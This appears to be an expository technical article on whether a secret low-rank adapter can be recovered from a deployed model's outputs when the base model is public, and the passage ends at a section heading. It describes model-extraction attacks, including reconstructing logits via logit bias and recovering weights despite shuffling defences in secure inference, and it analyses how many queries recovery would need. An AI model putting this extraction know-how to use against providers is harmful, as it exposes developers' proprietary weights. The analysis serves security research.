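# Identifying low-rank adapters inside a transformer from its outputs

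## The adapter, the known base model and what an outsider observes

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a large language model with limited computing resources. A developer freezes the weights of an existing model (the numbers that its original training produced) and trains a small correction to some of them. The existing model, called the base model, is often public, so anyone can download its weights. Developers often keep the correction, called the adapter, secret because it carries whatever their own data have added. When a company serves such a model to customers, outsiders therefore already know almost all of the network. The question is whether someone with the base model and query access to the adapted one could work out the adapter.

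Some designs already treat the adapter as an asset to protect. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system in which a cloud operator runs the adapted model inside isolated hardware. The adapter's owner keeps the decryption key, and the base model does not need to be confidential. The threat model excludes "black-box model extraction through legitimate outputs". Encryption can't prevent this kind of extraction, because the outputs depend on the adapter and have to leave the machine.

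### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another.

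Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions using four weight matrices called projections. The query and key projections produce vectors whose dot products go through a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one. These weights determine how much each earlier position contributes. The value projection produces the content that the block collects from those positions, and the output projection maps that content back into the residual stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the four matrices.

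The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector into a larger number of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and another matrix brings the result back to the original width. Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the vector. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, so the result does not depend on the vector's overall length. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. An activation is any vector that enters or leaves one of these parts on a given input.

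Most of the weights are used in matrix multiplications, which are linear. The attention softmax, the neurons and the normalisation are nonlinear, and these lie between almost any inner weight and the logits.

### The adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. Take a base-model matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would change all m×n entries. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds an update of restricted form:

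W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

The factor B has size m×r and the factor A has size r×n, where the rank r is much smaller than m or n. The developer chooses the constant α to set the scale of ΔW. For each activation x, A compresses x to r numbers and B maps those numbers to m outputs, so the contribution ΔWx is always a combination of the same r directions. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base. After training, the developer can permanently add ΔW to W₀. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the base, so an outsider cannot detect the adapter from response times.

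The design rests on the hypothesis that the weight changes a new task requires have low rank. On GPT-3, where the full rank was as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Using rank 4 on the query and value projections shrank the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. They adapted only the attention matrices, but later work has adapted others too. The adapter in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) covers all four attention matrices and all three feed-forward matrices at every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model.

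The running example from here on is a 4096×4096 matrix with a rank-8 adapter. This is a realistic size, as Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8-billion-parameter model a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads, which makes the query and output projections square. The key and value projections are narrower because they have only 8 heads, and *Turbo Connection* (2026) lists their output dimension as 1,024 and the feed-forward width as 14,336. The full 4096×4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. The adapter's two factors together have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, about 0.4 per cent of that. With α = 16, which *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) pairs with rank 8, the multiplier α/r is 2.

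An adapter on a single matrix is the easy case. A rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices in all 32 layers of the same model would change 224 matrices and contain about 21 million numbers. The name LoRA can also refer to variants of the original method. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) trains 65,537 parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its low-rank map acts directly on the residual stream. Here, LoRA has its original meaning of a low-rank update to a weight matrix.

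### Why depth hides the change

Suppose the secret update ΔW were on the unembedding matrix, the model's last weight matrix. No earlier weight would have changed, so the outsider could run the base model to compute exactly the activation h that enters this matrix. The adapted model's logits minus the base model's logits on the same input would then equal ΔWh, and 4,096 prompts with linearly independent values of h would determine every entry of ΔW. An observer who knows far less can still learn about the output layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) reports recovering the output layers of deployed OpenAI models, up to a linear change of coordinates, without any prior knowledge of the weights.

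Now put the same update on the attention output projection of a middle layer. Its input x is still computable, because everything below it is untouched base model. The adapter adds ΔWx to the residual stream. After that the normalisation steps rescale the altered stream, later heads shift their attention, neurons respond differently, and each later layer adds a contribution that depends on all of this. The logits come at the end of the whole process. For a small update, and looking at one token position only, the output difference is approximately

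Δz ≈ J ΔW x

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation that the adapter changes. The outsider can compute J too, since to this approximation it belongs to the base model. But J varies from prompt to prompt, and it can shrink some directions almost to nothing. The adapter also acts at every token position, and attention in later layers mixes those effects before they reach the logits.

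Elhage and colleagues found hints of one mechanism for such shrinking. Some neurons and heads seem to clear parts of the residual stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote there and adding its negative. If an adapter wrote in a direction that was cleared this way, its contribution might barely affect the output. If the developer has adapted several layers, an outsider also no longer knows x above the lowest adapter, because x depends on the secret updates below.

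Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack past one layer, which they attributed to the nonlinearity. This does not settle whether an adapter can be identified from outputs, because an observer who has the base model already knows nearly all the parameters, while their attack assumes no knowledge of them.

### What a service lets the outsider see

The most revealing form of access exposes activations inside the network. This happens in some forms of secure inference, a family of cryptographic protocols that hide the customer's input from the server and the server's weights from the customer. Nonlinear layers account for most of the overhead in these protocols, so some systems reveal intermediate activations to the customer, who computes those layers in plaintext. To protect the weights, these systems randomly shuffle the entries of each activation. Even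 a vector of 100 entries has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings, too many to guess.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that guessing is unnecessary. The protocols round numbers with a small random error, so sending the same prompt repeatedly yields almost identical activations, each shuffled differently. By matching the entries closest in value, the observer can put all the vectors into one common order, though they never learn which order it is. A linear layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so every visible pair of input and output gives linear equations in the unknown weights. Once the observer has as many linearly independent inputs as the layer has input dimensions, those equations have a single solution.

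On two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the attack recovered the weights with differences of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² from the originals, apart from a reordering of rows and columns, at an estimated query cost of under a dollar. Li and colleagues report that accuracy falls as models grow. In the running example, the adapter would be even easier to recover if the outsider could see the activations, because subtracting W₀x from the observed output leaves ΔWx.

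A weaker form of access, so far only theoretical, lets the observer feed in any real-valued vectors and see the raw numerical output. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) assumes this kind of access. Because the observer chooses the inputs, they can probe one direction at a time, or change an input very slightly and see how the output changes.

Real services accept tokens, which are discrete, so an observer can't vary an input by arbitrarily small amounts. With full logits, the observer still gets one number per vocabulary token for each prompt, but only at activations that some text produces. Carlini and colleagues, who put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, knew of no commercial service that returned full logits and treated the case as a stepping stone.

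Services that returned any numbers returned only a handful of log-probabilities. A log-probability equals the logit minus a constant shared by all tokens on that prompt, so it reveals differences between logits but not their absolute level. Carlini and colleagues got around the limit of five visible tokens with logit bias, an option that lets a customer raise the scores of chosen tokens. They raised four tokens at a time into the visible five and rebuilt whole logit vectors with one query for every four logits, or about 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the disclosure. Whether an outsider can obtain full logits therefore depends partly on how many queries they are willing to make and which options the provider leaves available.

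An outsider who sees only the generated text has the weakest form of access. If the service samples tokens at random, the outsider can estimate their probabilities by repeating a prompt, but this is slow. Estimating a 10 per cent probability for a single token after a single prompt, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, takes 90,000 samples.

Outputs can nevertheless reveal a good deal about an adapter, including the subject area of its training data, without revealing its weights. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tried to predict that subject area on held-out datasets, where guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 64 per cent using features of the outputs on 200 neutral prompts, 61 per cent using activations, and 42 per cent using the adapter's own weights. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the order may mean little.

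### What "recovered" can mean

In the most literal sense, identifying the adapter means finding the factors B and A that the developer trained. Observing behaviour cannot establish these, because inserting an invertible 8×8 matrix and its inverse between the factors changes both but leaves their product unchanged, as *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains. According to *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the geometry of the factor space also changes with the rank of BA, and the number of entries in the factors does not measure how complex the adapter is to learn.

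A more sensible target is the product ΔW, which the developer merges into the base model and which includes the unknown α. Even ΔW may not be uniquely identifiable, because a transformer can have wider symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave every output unchanged. The shuffled matrices of Li and colleagues are an example. Reordering the outputs of one layer and the inputs of the next in the same way doesn't change what the network computes. An observer can therefore use the model's behaviour to identify ΔW only up to such symmetries.

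A functional copy only has to behave like the target on some set of inputs, whatever its weights. *StolenLoRA* (2025) defines adapter extraction this way, as training a substitute that mimics the target, and allows the substitute to use a different base model, in which case there is no matrix to compare with ΔW. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, meaning that it matches the target's performance in some domain, from its fidelity, meaning that it gives nearly the same output as the target on every valid input.

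For any of these targets, one can ask whether the answer is unique, whether anyone could compute it, and whether it is robust to noise. The first question is about identifiability. Weights are identifiable if the input-output behaviour determines them up to a stated set of equivalent weights. They are locally identifiable if no inequivalent weights in a small neighbourhood give the same outputs, though very different weights farther away still might.

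Even when only one answer is possible, computing it may be infeasible. Carlini and colleagues give an example from their work on recovering a model's output layer, which they can do only up to an unknown linear transformation. Infinitely many matrices therefore fit the observations. Large models often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and only one of those matrices should consist entirely of values that such a format can represent. This identifies the matrix in principle, but finding it is a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. No efficient method is known for all cases, although particular cases may be easy.

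Instability is harder to notice, because a problem can have a unique solution that changes greatly when the measurements change slightly. Take two unknowns with x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001. The unique solution is x = 1, y = 1. Raise the second measurement by 0.0001 and the solution becomes x = 0, y = 2. Li and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale, because their method depends on nearly identical activations, which make the equations nearly redundant. They used 16 times as many queries as the largest layer dimension and discarded the least reliable directions. Even so, the stolen GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 47.9, against the original's 21.1. Small errors in the weights had made its predictions much worse, and at most six minutes of ordinary training on text brought the perplexity down to 21.15 without any new information about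 the secret weights.

### Where the three positions part

One view is that the update can be recovered because it has so few unknowns. In the running example there are 65,536, and a single prompt can yield more logits than that. The opposing view is that many directions in weight space have no usable effect on the outputs, so further logits only repeat information from earlier ones. A third, more practical view is that the exact weights matter little, since anyone who wants the adapter's behaviour can train a model to copy it.

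Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to r × d is enough to recover the parameters of a single attention head of width d whose combined query-key matrix has rank r. They also prove that with several heads, different parameters can produce exactly the same function, so no number of queries can distinguish them.

The missing information therefore matters only if some of the updates that fit the observations would make the model behave differently on a prompt that nobody has tried. It doesn't matter if they all give the same model in different coordinates. The argument from few unknowns also requires the observer to know, or to detect from output differences, that the rank is 8 and not 80.

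The effect of nonlinearity is the least settled point. It breaks the simple equations that visible activations provide, which supports the sceptics. Yet Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, rotating the inner activations and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the output unchanged, and that a nonlinear function acting on each neuron separately removes this freedom. Nonlinearity therefore makes an inner adapter hard to compute, but it may also rule out some of the alternatives to that adapter.

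## Why the adapter looks recoverable from a linear approximation

The strongest argument for recovery starts from a linear approximation. Fine-tuning usually makes a small change, ΔW, to a model whose other weights are public, and a smooth function responds almost linearly to a small change. To the extent that this holds, each logit an outsider sees gives one linear equation in the entries of ΔW, and anyone with the base model can compute its coefficients.

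### From output differences to linear equations

Take a prompt x of T tokens and suppose that the developer has adapted a single matrix W₀. When the base model runs on x, an activation h_t enters this matrix at each position t, and the vector W₀h_t leaves it. The rest of the network turns these T vectors into the logits z for the next token. Call that remaining computation F:

z = F(W₀h₁, …, W₀h_T)

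F also depends on the parts of the residual stream that bypass the matrix, but those are the same in both models, because nothing below the adapter has changed. In the adapted model F receives W₀h_t + ΔWh_t at each position instead. The output difference is therefore exactly

Δz = F(W₀h₁ + ΔWh₁, …, W₀h_T + ΔWh_T) − F(W₀h₁, …, W₀h_T)

So far there is no approximation. The next step replaces F by its first-order Taylor expansion around the base model's own values. With one Jacobian J_t for the matrix's output at each position, the earlier single-position formula becomes a sum:

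Δz ≈ Σ_t J_t(x) ΔW h_t(x)

The omitted terms all contain ΔW at least twice, so halving the update halves the linear part but cuts the leading part of the error to a quarter. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) bounds the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear version when training penalises distance from the original weights. It also cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning does not always stay this close to linear.

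On the base model, one forward pass gives every h_t, and backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a network, gives the rows of every J_t. To see what a single logit contributes, pick one vocabulary token and let g_t be its row of J_t, written as a column. Its logit changes by about

Σ_t g_tᵀ ΔW h_t

which is a weighted sum of the entries of ΔW. The entry in row i and column j has the weight Σ_t g_t,i h_t,j, a known number. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, use the same expansion to study how LoRA training compares with ordinary fine-tuning. In their version for a layer that acts once per input, the matrix of weights is the single product ghᵀ, with no sum over t.

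To treat this as an ordinary linear system, stack the columns of ΔW into one long vector, written vec(ΔW). The standard identity is vec(PQR) = (Rᵀ ⊗ P) vec(Q), where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. For a row vector hᵀ and a matrix J, the product hᵀ ⊗ J consists of copies of J placed side by side, each multiplied by one entry of h. The formula becomes

Δz ≈ [Σ_t h_tᵀ ⊗ J_t] vec(ΔW)

Stacking the results from many prompts gives y ≈ M vec(ΔW), where y holds all the observed output differences and M is known.

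A constructed example small enough to check by hand has a 2×2 update of rank one:

ΔW = [[0.3, −0.1], [0.6, −0.2]]

Suppose that ΔW = [[0.3, −0.1], [0.6, −0.2]], whose second row is twice its first, and that a one-token prompt gives h = (1, 2) and J = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. The Kronecker product hᵀ ⊗ J is J followed by 2J, so its rows are (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2, 2). Multiplying it by vec(ΔW) = (0.3, 0.6, −0.1, −0.2) gives output differences of 0.1 and 0.3. Computing J(ΔWh) directly gives the same numbers, since ΔWh = (0.1, 0.2). An outsider who knows the two rows and sees the output differences has two equations in the four unknown entries of ΔW.

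With several adapted layers, secret updates in lower layers change the activations that enter the adapters above. The linear approximation also removes this difficulty, because the change is proportional to the lower updates, and multiplying it by an upper adapter's ΔW gives a second-order term. To first order, each adapter acts on the base model's activations and the effects add up. The system has more unknowns, but every coefficient can still be computed.

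### Counting unknowns and equations

Low rank reduces the number of unknowns by slightly more than the size of the factors suggests. B and A together have r(m + n) entries, but the freedom to insert an invertible r×r matrix and its inverse between them accounts for r² of these and has no effect on ΔW. Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2020), in *On characteristic rank for matrix and tensor completion*, make the same correction: the matrices of rank r form a smooth curved surface whose dimension is

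r(m + n − r)

This is the number of degrees of freedom, or how many independent numbers are needed to distinguish one such matrix from those near it. For the running example it is 8 × (4096 + 4096 − 8) = 65,472, which is 64 fewer than the number of entries in the factors.

The 2×2 example has 1 × (2 + 2 − 1) = 3 degrees of freedom. Suppose an outsider learns three of its entries, 0.3 and −0.1 in the first row and 0.6 below the 0.3. The rows of a rank-one matrix are proportional, so the fourth entry must be 0.6 × (−0.1) / 0.3 = −0.2. This works for almost every rank-one matrix but fails if the top-left entry is zero, because the formula then divides by zero.

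Each query can supply at most 4,096 independent equations. A service might return more than 100,000 logits, but the unembedding matrix computes all of them from a single final vector of width 4,096, so the output difference is that matrix times the change in the vector. Dividing the 65,472 degrees of freedom by 4,096 gives 15.98, so by this count alone, 16 full-logit queries could be enough for recovery. The larger adapter, with rank 8 on all seven matrices in all 32 layers, has 20,957,184 degrees of freedom and would need 5,117 queries, before allowing for different updates that compensate for one another across matrices.

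Sixteen is a lower bound that assumes every equation adds new information. That assumption fails badly when, for example, the adapter is on the attention output projection of the last layer. The projection's outputs at earlier positions cannot reach the final position, so only one h matters per prompt. In the best case, where the Jacobian loses no information, a full-logit query reveals all 4,096 entries of the vector ΔWh. But every such vector is a combination of the same eight directions. After eight prompts with suitably different activations, the outsider knows those directions, and each later prompt adds only eight new numbers, however many logits it returns.

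In this case, 16 prompts determine the product of ΔW with 16 known vectors, which is a 4096×16 matrix of rank 8. This matrix has 8 × (4096 + 16 − 8) = 32,832 degrees of freedom, about half of what is needed to determine ΔW. Determining all of ΔW takes 4,096 prompts, as many as for a full-rank update. The low rank reduces only the number of logits the outsider needs from each prompt.

An adapter in a middle layer is easier to recover because attention carries its effects from every position to the last one, so a long prompt mixes many activations into one set of logits. Even so, the activations from all prompts and positions must together span all 4,096 input dimensions. If they miss a dimension, the developer could change how ΔW acts on it without changing any observed output. Sixteen prompts would therefore need at least 4,096 token positions in total, or 256 each on average.

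### What matrix sensing guarantees

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem, called low-rank matrix sensing, for applications from recommender systems to quantum physics. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a set of known measurement matrices and one number for each. Each number is the sum of the unknown matrix's entries, weighted by the entries of the corresponding measurement matrix, as in the first-order formula.

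Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits all the numbers is NP-hard in general, so the usual method minimises the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These are non-negative numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. Minimising their sum tends to push the small ones to exactly zero. The problem is also convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard algorithms can solve it.

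Minimizing the nuclear norm, a standard method, can fail to find an update that the data determine. If the bottom-right entry of the 2×2 example is hidden, the method recovers the correct value, −0.2, where the nuclear norm is about 0.707, compared with about 0.762 at zero. If the 0.6 is hidden instead, the other three entries still determine it because the rows must be proportional. But the nuclear norm is now smallest at 0.1, where it equals 0.5, so the method returns the wrong matrix, which has rank two.

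Nuclear-norm minimisation provably avoids such failures for some kinds of measurement. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo proved this in 2010 for measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, according to *Matrix Recovery from Rank-One Projection Measurements via Nonconvex Minimization* (2018). The result closest to the adapter problem is in Cai and Zhang's *ROP* (2013). Each measurement there has the form βᵀXγ, where X is the unknown matrix and β and γ are vectors of independent normal random numbers. A single logit has this form when only one token position matters, with g in place of β and h in place of γ.

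Cai and Zhang prove that nuclear-norm minimisation recovers every matrix of rank r exactly once the number of measurements exceeds a constant multiple of r(m + n), with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially as the number of measurements grows. No method could do much better, since any method needs at least r(m + n − r) measurements. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but in their simulations 5r times the larger dimension was enough. For the running example that would be 163,840 measurements, 2.5 times the number of degrees of freedom. Forty full-logit queries would supply that many if each gave 4,096 useful equations.

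The proof requires that, for every nonzero low-rank matrix, the average absolute value of the measurements divided by the overall size of the matrix lies between two fixed positive numbers. This rules out low-rank matrices for which nearly all the measurements are close to zero. The condition must hold for matrices of rank up to at least twice that of the unknown, because the difference between two candidate matrices of rank 8 can have rank 16. Random vectors satisfy the condition with high probability because they have no preferred directions, so no low-rank matrix gives near-zero measurements for all of them.

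An outsider querying a transformer can't choose h and g freely, because they choose only the prompts and the base model then determines both vectors. The text produces the activations h, and the vectors g depend on how later layers respond to that text. The equations also don't each have a new pair of vectors, since all the logits from one query share the same set of activations. With several positions, the measurement matrix is a sum of products rather than a single product, which the theorem doesn't cover either. Bhattamishra and colleagues can use matrix-sensing results for a single attention head because their learner feeds in arbitrary vectors and so designs the measurements.

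The kind of measurement can matter more than the number of measurements. Cai and Zhang give the example of a matrix with one nonzero row, measured by sampling entries at random. At the size of the running example, a rank-one matrix like this has only 8,191 degrees of freedom. A random half of its entries gives more than eight million numbers, but nearly all of them are zeros from the empty rows. About half of the nonzero row remains unobserved, and knowing that the matrix has low rank doesn't help recover the missing entries.

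### The test for fixed measurements

A test computed directly from the measurements that the base model provides can replace guarantees for random measurements. Shapiro, Xie and Zhang (2018) developed this test in *Matrix completion with deterministic pattern* for matrices with a fixed pattern of visible entries. It uses only the linear map from the matrix to the observations, so it extends to the first-order formula.

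Start from the true factors and change each slightly, to B + δB and A + δA. The product changes by

δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

and the last term is negligible when the changes are small. The matrices of the form δB·A + B·δA make up the tangent space, a flat approximation to the surface of rank-r matrices at the point BA. (The scaling constant α/r can be absorbed into B.) If the measurement map sends some nonzero matrix in this space to zero, the outsider can move the update in that direction without changing the predicted outputs to first order. If it sends none of them to zero, no other matrix of rank r close to the true one fits the observations, and the update is locally identifiable within the linear model.

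The test treats each measurement as a linear function of the entries of δB and δA. For a measurement matrix G, the coefficients are the entries of GAᵀ and BᵀG, so each logit gives one row of 65,536 coefficients in the running example. The test stacks these rows into a matrix and computes its rank. The rank cannot exceed 65,472, because the changes δB = BS and δA = −SA cancel for every 8×8 matrix S, which removes 64 dimensions. The update passes if the rank reaches this maximum.

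The table applies the test to the 2×2 example, where the maximum is 3.

| What the outsider observes | Rank found by the test | Rank-one matrices that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Top row and lower-left entry | 3 | One |
| The two diagonal entries | 2 | Infinitely many |
| The diagonal entries and the sum of the other two | 3 | Two |
| The diagonal entries and 6 × (upper right) − (lower left) | 2 | One, but unstable |

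If only the diagonal is known, the remaining entries can be any pair whose product is −0.06. Shapiro and colleagues work through a version of this example in their 2020 lecture note.

The third case shows why passing the test establishes only local identifiability. The two unseen entries have a sum of 0.5 and a product of −0.06, so they are 0.6 and −0.1, but the observed entries don't determine which is which. Both ΔW and its transpose therefore fit. Neither has another solution near it, but an observer could still choose the wrong one. The same happens in larger problems. Shapiro and colleagues cite an old example of two different 6×6 symmetric matrices of rank 3 that agree in all 30 off-diagonal entries.

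In the last case the solution is unique even though the test fails. The third observation is 6 × (−0.1) − 0.6 = −1.2, and only the true ΔW fits. If that observation were −1.2006, there would be two solutions, with lower-left entries of about 0.581 and 0.619 instead of 0.6. The entry would move by about 32 times the error in the observation. If the observation were −1.1994, no rank-one matrix would fit. Shapiro and colleagues prove that failing the test always brings this kind of instability, so a usable estimate requires passing it.

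An outsider can predict how a typical adapter would fare on the test, without knowing the secret factors or sending a query, by drawing random factors and running the test on those. This works because, for a given rank and set of measurements, either almost every matrix of that rank passes or none does. Shapiro and colleagues show this for visible entries, and the reasoning carries over to other linear measurements because the rank checked by the test can fall below its usual value only where certain polynomials in B and A vanish. The outsider does need to know the adapter's location and rank. A trained adapter also isn't random, and it could lie close to the exceptional set where those polynomials vanish. The rank checked by the test would then still be full, but the solution would be almost as unstable as in the last row of the table.

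The calculation is large but feasible at the scale of the running example. A table with 65,536 rows and columns takes about 17 GB at four bytes per number, whereas the full matrix M with as many rows would take more than 4 TB. Zheng and Proutiere write down the same combination of Jacobian and factors to choose good starting factors for LoRA training. At full scale, they compute the Jacobian products with a standard approximation that simplifies the interactions between tokens. This is reasonable for training, but it would discard some of the variety that an outsider needs from long prompts.

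Even when the test succeeds, an outsider with more than 65,472 equations shouldn't expect an exact solution. The first-order formula omits terms, so the observed differences won't match its predictions perfectly, and in general no rank-8 matrix will satisfy all the equations. The outsider can instead look for the rank-8 matrix with the smallest total error, which Shapiro and colleagues recommend over requiring an exact fit.

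### Finite probes without the approximation

A result about nonlinear networks also supports the case for recovery. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, September 2026) proves that a finite number of inputs, which it calls probes, can determine a nonlinear network's whole function. The network must take real-valued inputs and be analytic, meaning that near every point its outputs equal a convergent power series in its inputs and parameters. If it has q unknown parameters, then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, any two parameter settings that give the same outputs on all the probes give the same outputs on every input.

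A familiar version of this is that n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n. The proof uses pairs of parameter settings, which together have 2q dimensions. After the first probe, some pairs still give matching outputs. Some of these pairs define the same function, so no probe can separate them. The others differ on some input, and roughly speaking, each further probe reduces the dimension of this second group by at least one, so none are left after 2q + 1 probes. Analyticity matters because an analytic function that vanishes on any small region vanishes everywhere, so two different functions can't agree across a whole region of inputs.

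The theorem covers transformers built from analytic components, which include the attention softmax and SiLU, a smooth activation function common in recent language models. Because the base model is public, its weights count as constants and only the factors B and A are unknown. For the running example q is 65,536, so 131,073 generic probes would determine the adapted model's function exactly. If the base model's 8 billion weights were also unknown, there would be more than a hundred thousand times as many unknowns, and the bound would be about 16 billion probes.

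The figure of 131,073 is far larger than 16 for two reasons. The argument uses only whether two models' outputs on a probe are equal, so it gains nothing from the thousands of numbers each probe returns. It also requires one fixed list of probes to separate every pair of possible adapters, which is harder than separating a single adapter from its neighbours. Sarangi and colleagues show that a guarantee this general can hardly use fewer probes. They construct small networks with sine activations for which 2q − 2 probes can fail, and not only for a few unlucky choices of probe. With one hidden neuron, such a network has four parameters. Six probes can fail to distinguish two different functions, but nine generic probes always distinguish them.

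Seeing activations inside the network reduces the number of probes needed. For an analytic network built from successive layers, Sarangi and colleagues prove that q + q_max + 1 probes suffice if the observer sees the output of every layer, where q_max is the largest number of unknown parameters in any layer. With adapters on all seven matrices in all 32 layers, this is about 21.6 million probes instead of 41.9 million. With a single adapted matrix, seeing the layer outputs doesn't reduce the number, because one layer holds all the unknowns and q_max equals q.

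More specific architectures allow larger reductions. In a fully connected network with a one-to-one activation function, such as tanh, an observer can undo the nonlinearity at each layer and solve linear equations for the weights. For almost every such network, one probe more than the width of the widest layer is enough to determine the weights themselves. For a stack of attention layers with width d and at most h heads each, d(2h + 1) + 1 probes are enough, or 266,241 for a width of 4,096 and 32 heads. Sarangi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward blocks and normalisation from this result to keep the mathematics manageable. These probes determine what each attention layer computes, but not the matrices inside it.

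Smoothness is essential. The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a sharp corner and is not analytic. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of probes can identify all ReLU networks. For any such set, three hidden neurons can produce a "hat", a function that is zero except for a small peak between two neighbouring probes, so networks with different hats can give the same outputs on every probe.

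Their networks have no known base, but a small construction shows that knowing the base and having an update of rank one doesn't remove the problem. Let the base compute

ReLU(2x − 1) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(2x − 1)

which is zero for every x. The first-layer weights form a 3×1 matrix with entries 2, 2 and 2. Now add the update with entries 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The adapted network computes

ReLU(2.3x − 1) − 2·ReLU(2.2x − 1) + ReLU(2.1x − 1)

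Below x = 1/2.3, or about 0.435, all three terms are zero. Above x = 1/2.1, or about 0.476, all three are active and cancel exactly. Between these points the output peaks at about 0.045. An outsider who probes at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 sees an output difference of exactly zero, and can't tell this adapter from no adapter. Adding probes doesn't help in general, because another update of the same kind can have its peak in any gap that remains.

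This is less of a problem if the outsider will accept an approximate answer. For ReLU networks with bounded weights, Sarangi and colleagues prove that two networks that agree on enough random probes are close on average over the distribution the probes came from. The number of probes required grows roughly as the depth times q ln q. A narrow hat can still go undetected, but only because it changes the output on very few inputs.

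None of these results gives an efficient way to find an adapter from its outputs alone. The results for final outputs show that the answers on a list of probes determine a function, but not how to compute it or which of several equivalent sets of weights the developer trained. They also assume that outputs are exact and that inputs can be any real vectors. Prompts of a given length form a finite set, which has zero volume among all real-valued inputs, so a result that holds for "almost any" choice of probes could fail for every prompt a customer could type.

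## Why parts of the adapter leave little or no trace in the outputs

An outsider can have more equations than unknowns and still learn nothing about some parts of the adapter. Some parts of ΔW may never affect an output, either because no prompt produces an activation they act on or because later layers discard whatever they add. Others may affect the outputs so weakly that noise and rounding hide the effect.

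### Input directions that no prompt reaches

An adapted matrix influences the rest of the network only through the vectors ΔWh, one for each activation h that enters it. Suppose that the activations from all possible prompts lie in a subspace U, which has fewer dimensions than the matrix has columns. Let P be the projection onto U, so that Ph = h for every such activation, and let C be any matrix of the same size as ΔW. Then

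(ΔW + C(I − P))h = ΔWh

because (I − P)h = 0. The later layers receive identical vectors under both updates, so the logits are identical too. This argument uses no linear approximation, and no number of queries can tell the two updates apart.

Low rank restricts C but does not fully determine it. The update can be written as BA, with the scaling constant absorbed into B. Adding to A any matrix D whose rows are perpendicular to U gives a new update, B(A + D), that still has rank at most r and acts on every reachable activation exactly as before. D has r free numbers for each dimension that the prompts miss. In the running example, each missed dimension therefore leaves 8 numbers undetermined, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted update.

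The 2×2 example from the linear approximation has B = (1, 2)ᵀ and A = (0.3, −0.1). If every prompt gives a multiple of h = (1, 2), an outsider can't detect the addition of 0.1 times (2, −1) to A, because (2, −1) is perpendicular to h. The new A is (0.5, −0.2), and both the old and new updates send h to (0.1, 0.2). Earlier, the outsider could use low rank to fill in a single hidden entry because they had seen the other entry in the same column. Here they have no information about how any row acts on the missing direction, so they have no known value to scale.

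Real networks do contain missing directions. LayerNorm, a normalisation step that older models use in place of RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of each vector's entries. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) notes that this removes one dimension. A bias term after the normalisation can restore it. A neuron that stays at zero on every prompt has the same effect on the matrix that takes it as input, because the matching column is always multiplied by zero.

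At one token position, the gradient of the training loss with respect to A is Bᵀghᵀ, where g is here the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of h. Plain gradient descent therefore can't change A in a direction where h has no component at any position in the training data. Whatever an outsider fails to recover in that direction comes from A's random initialisation, not from the developer's data. This holds only roughly with Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

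### Output directions that later layers discard

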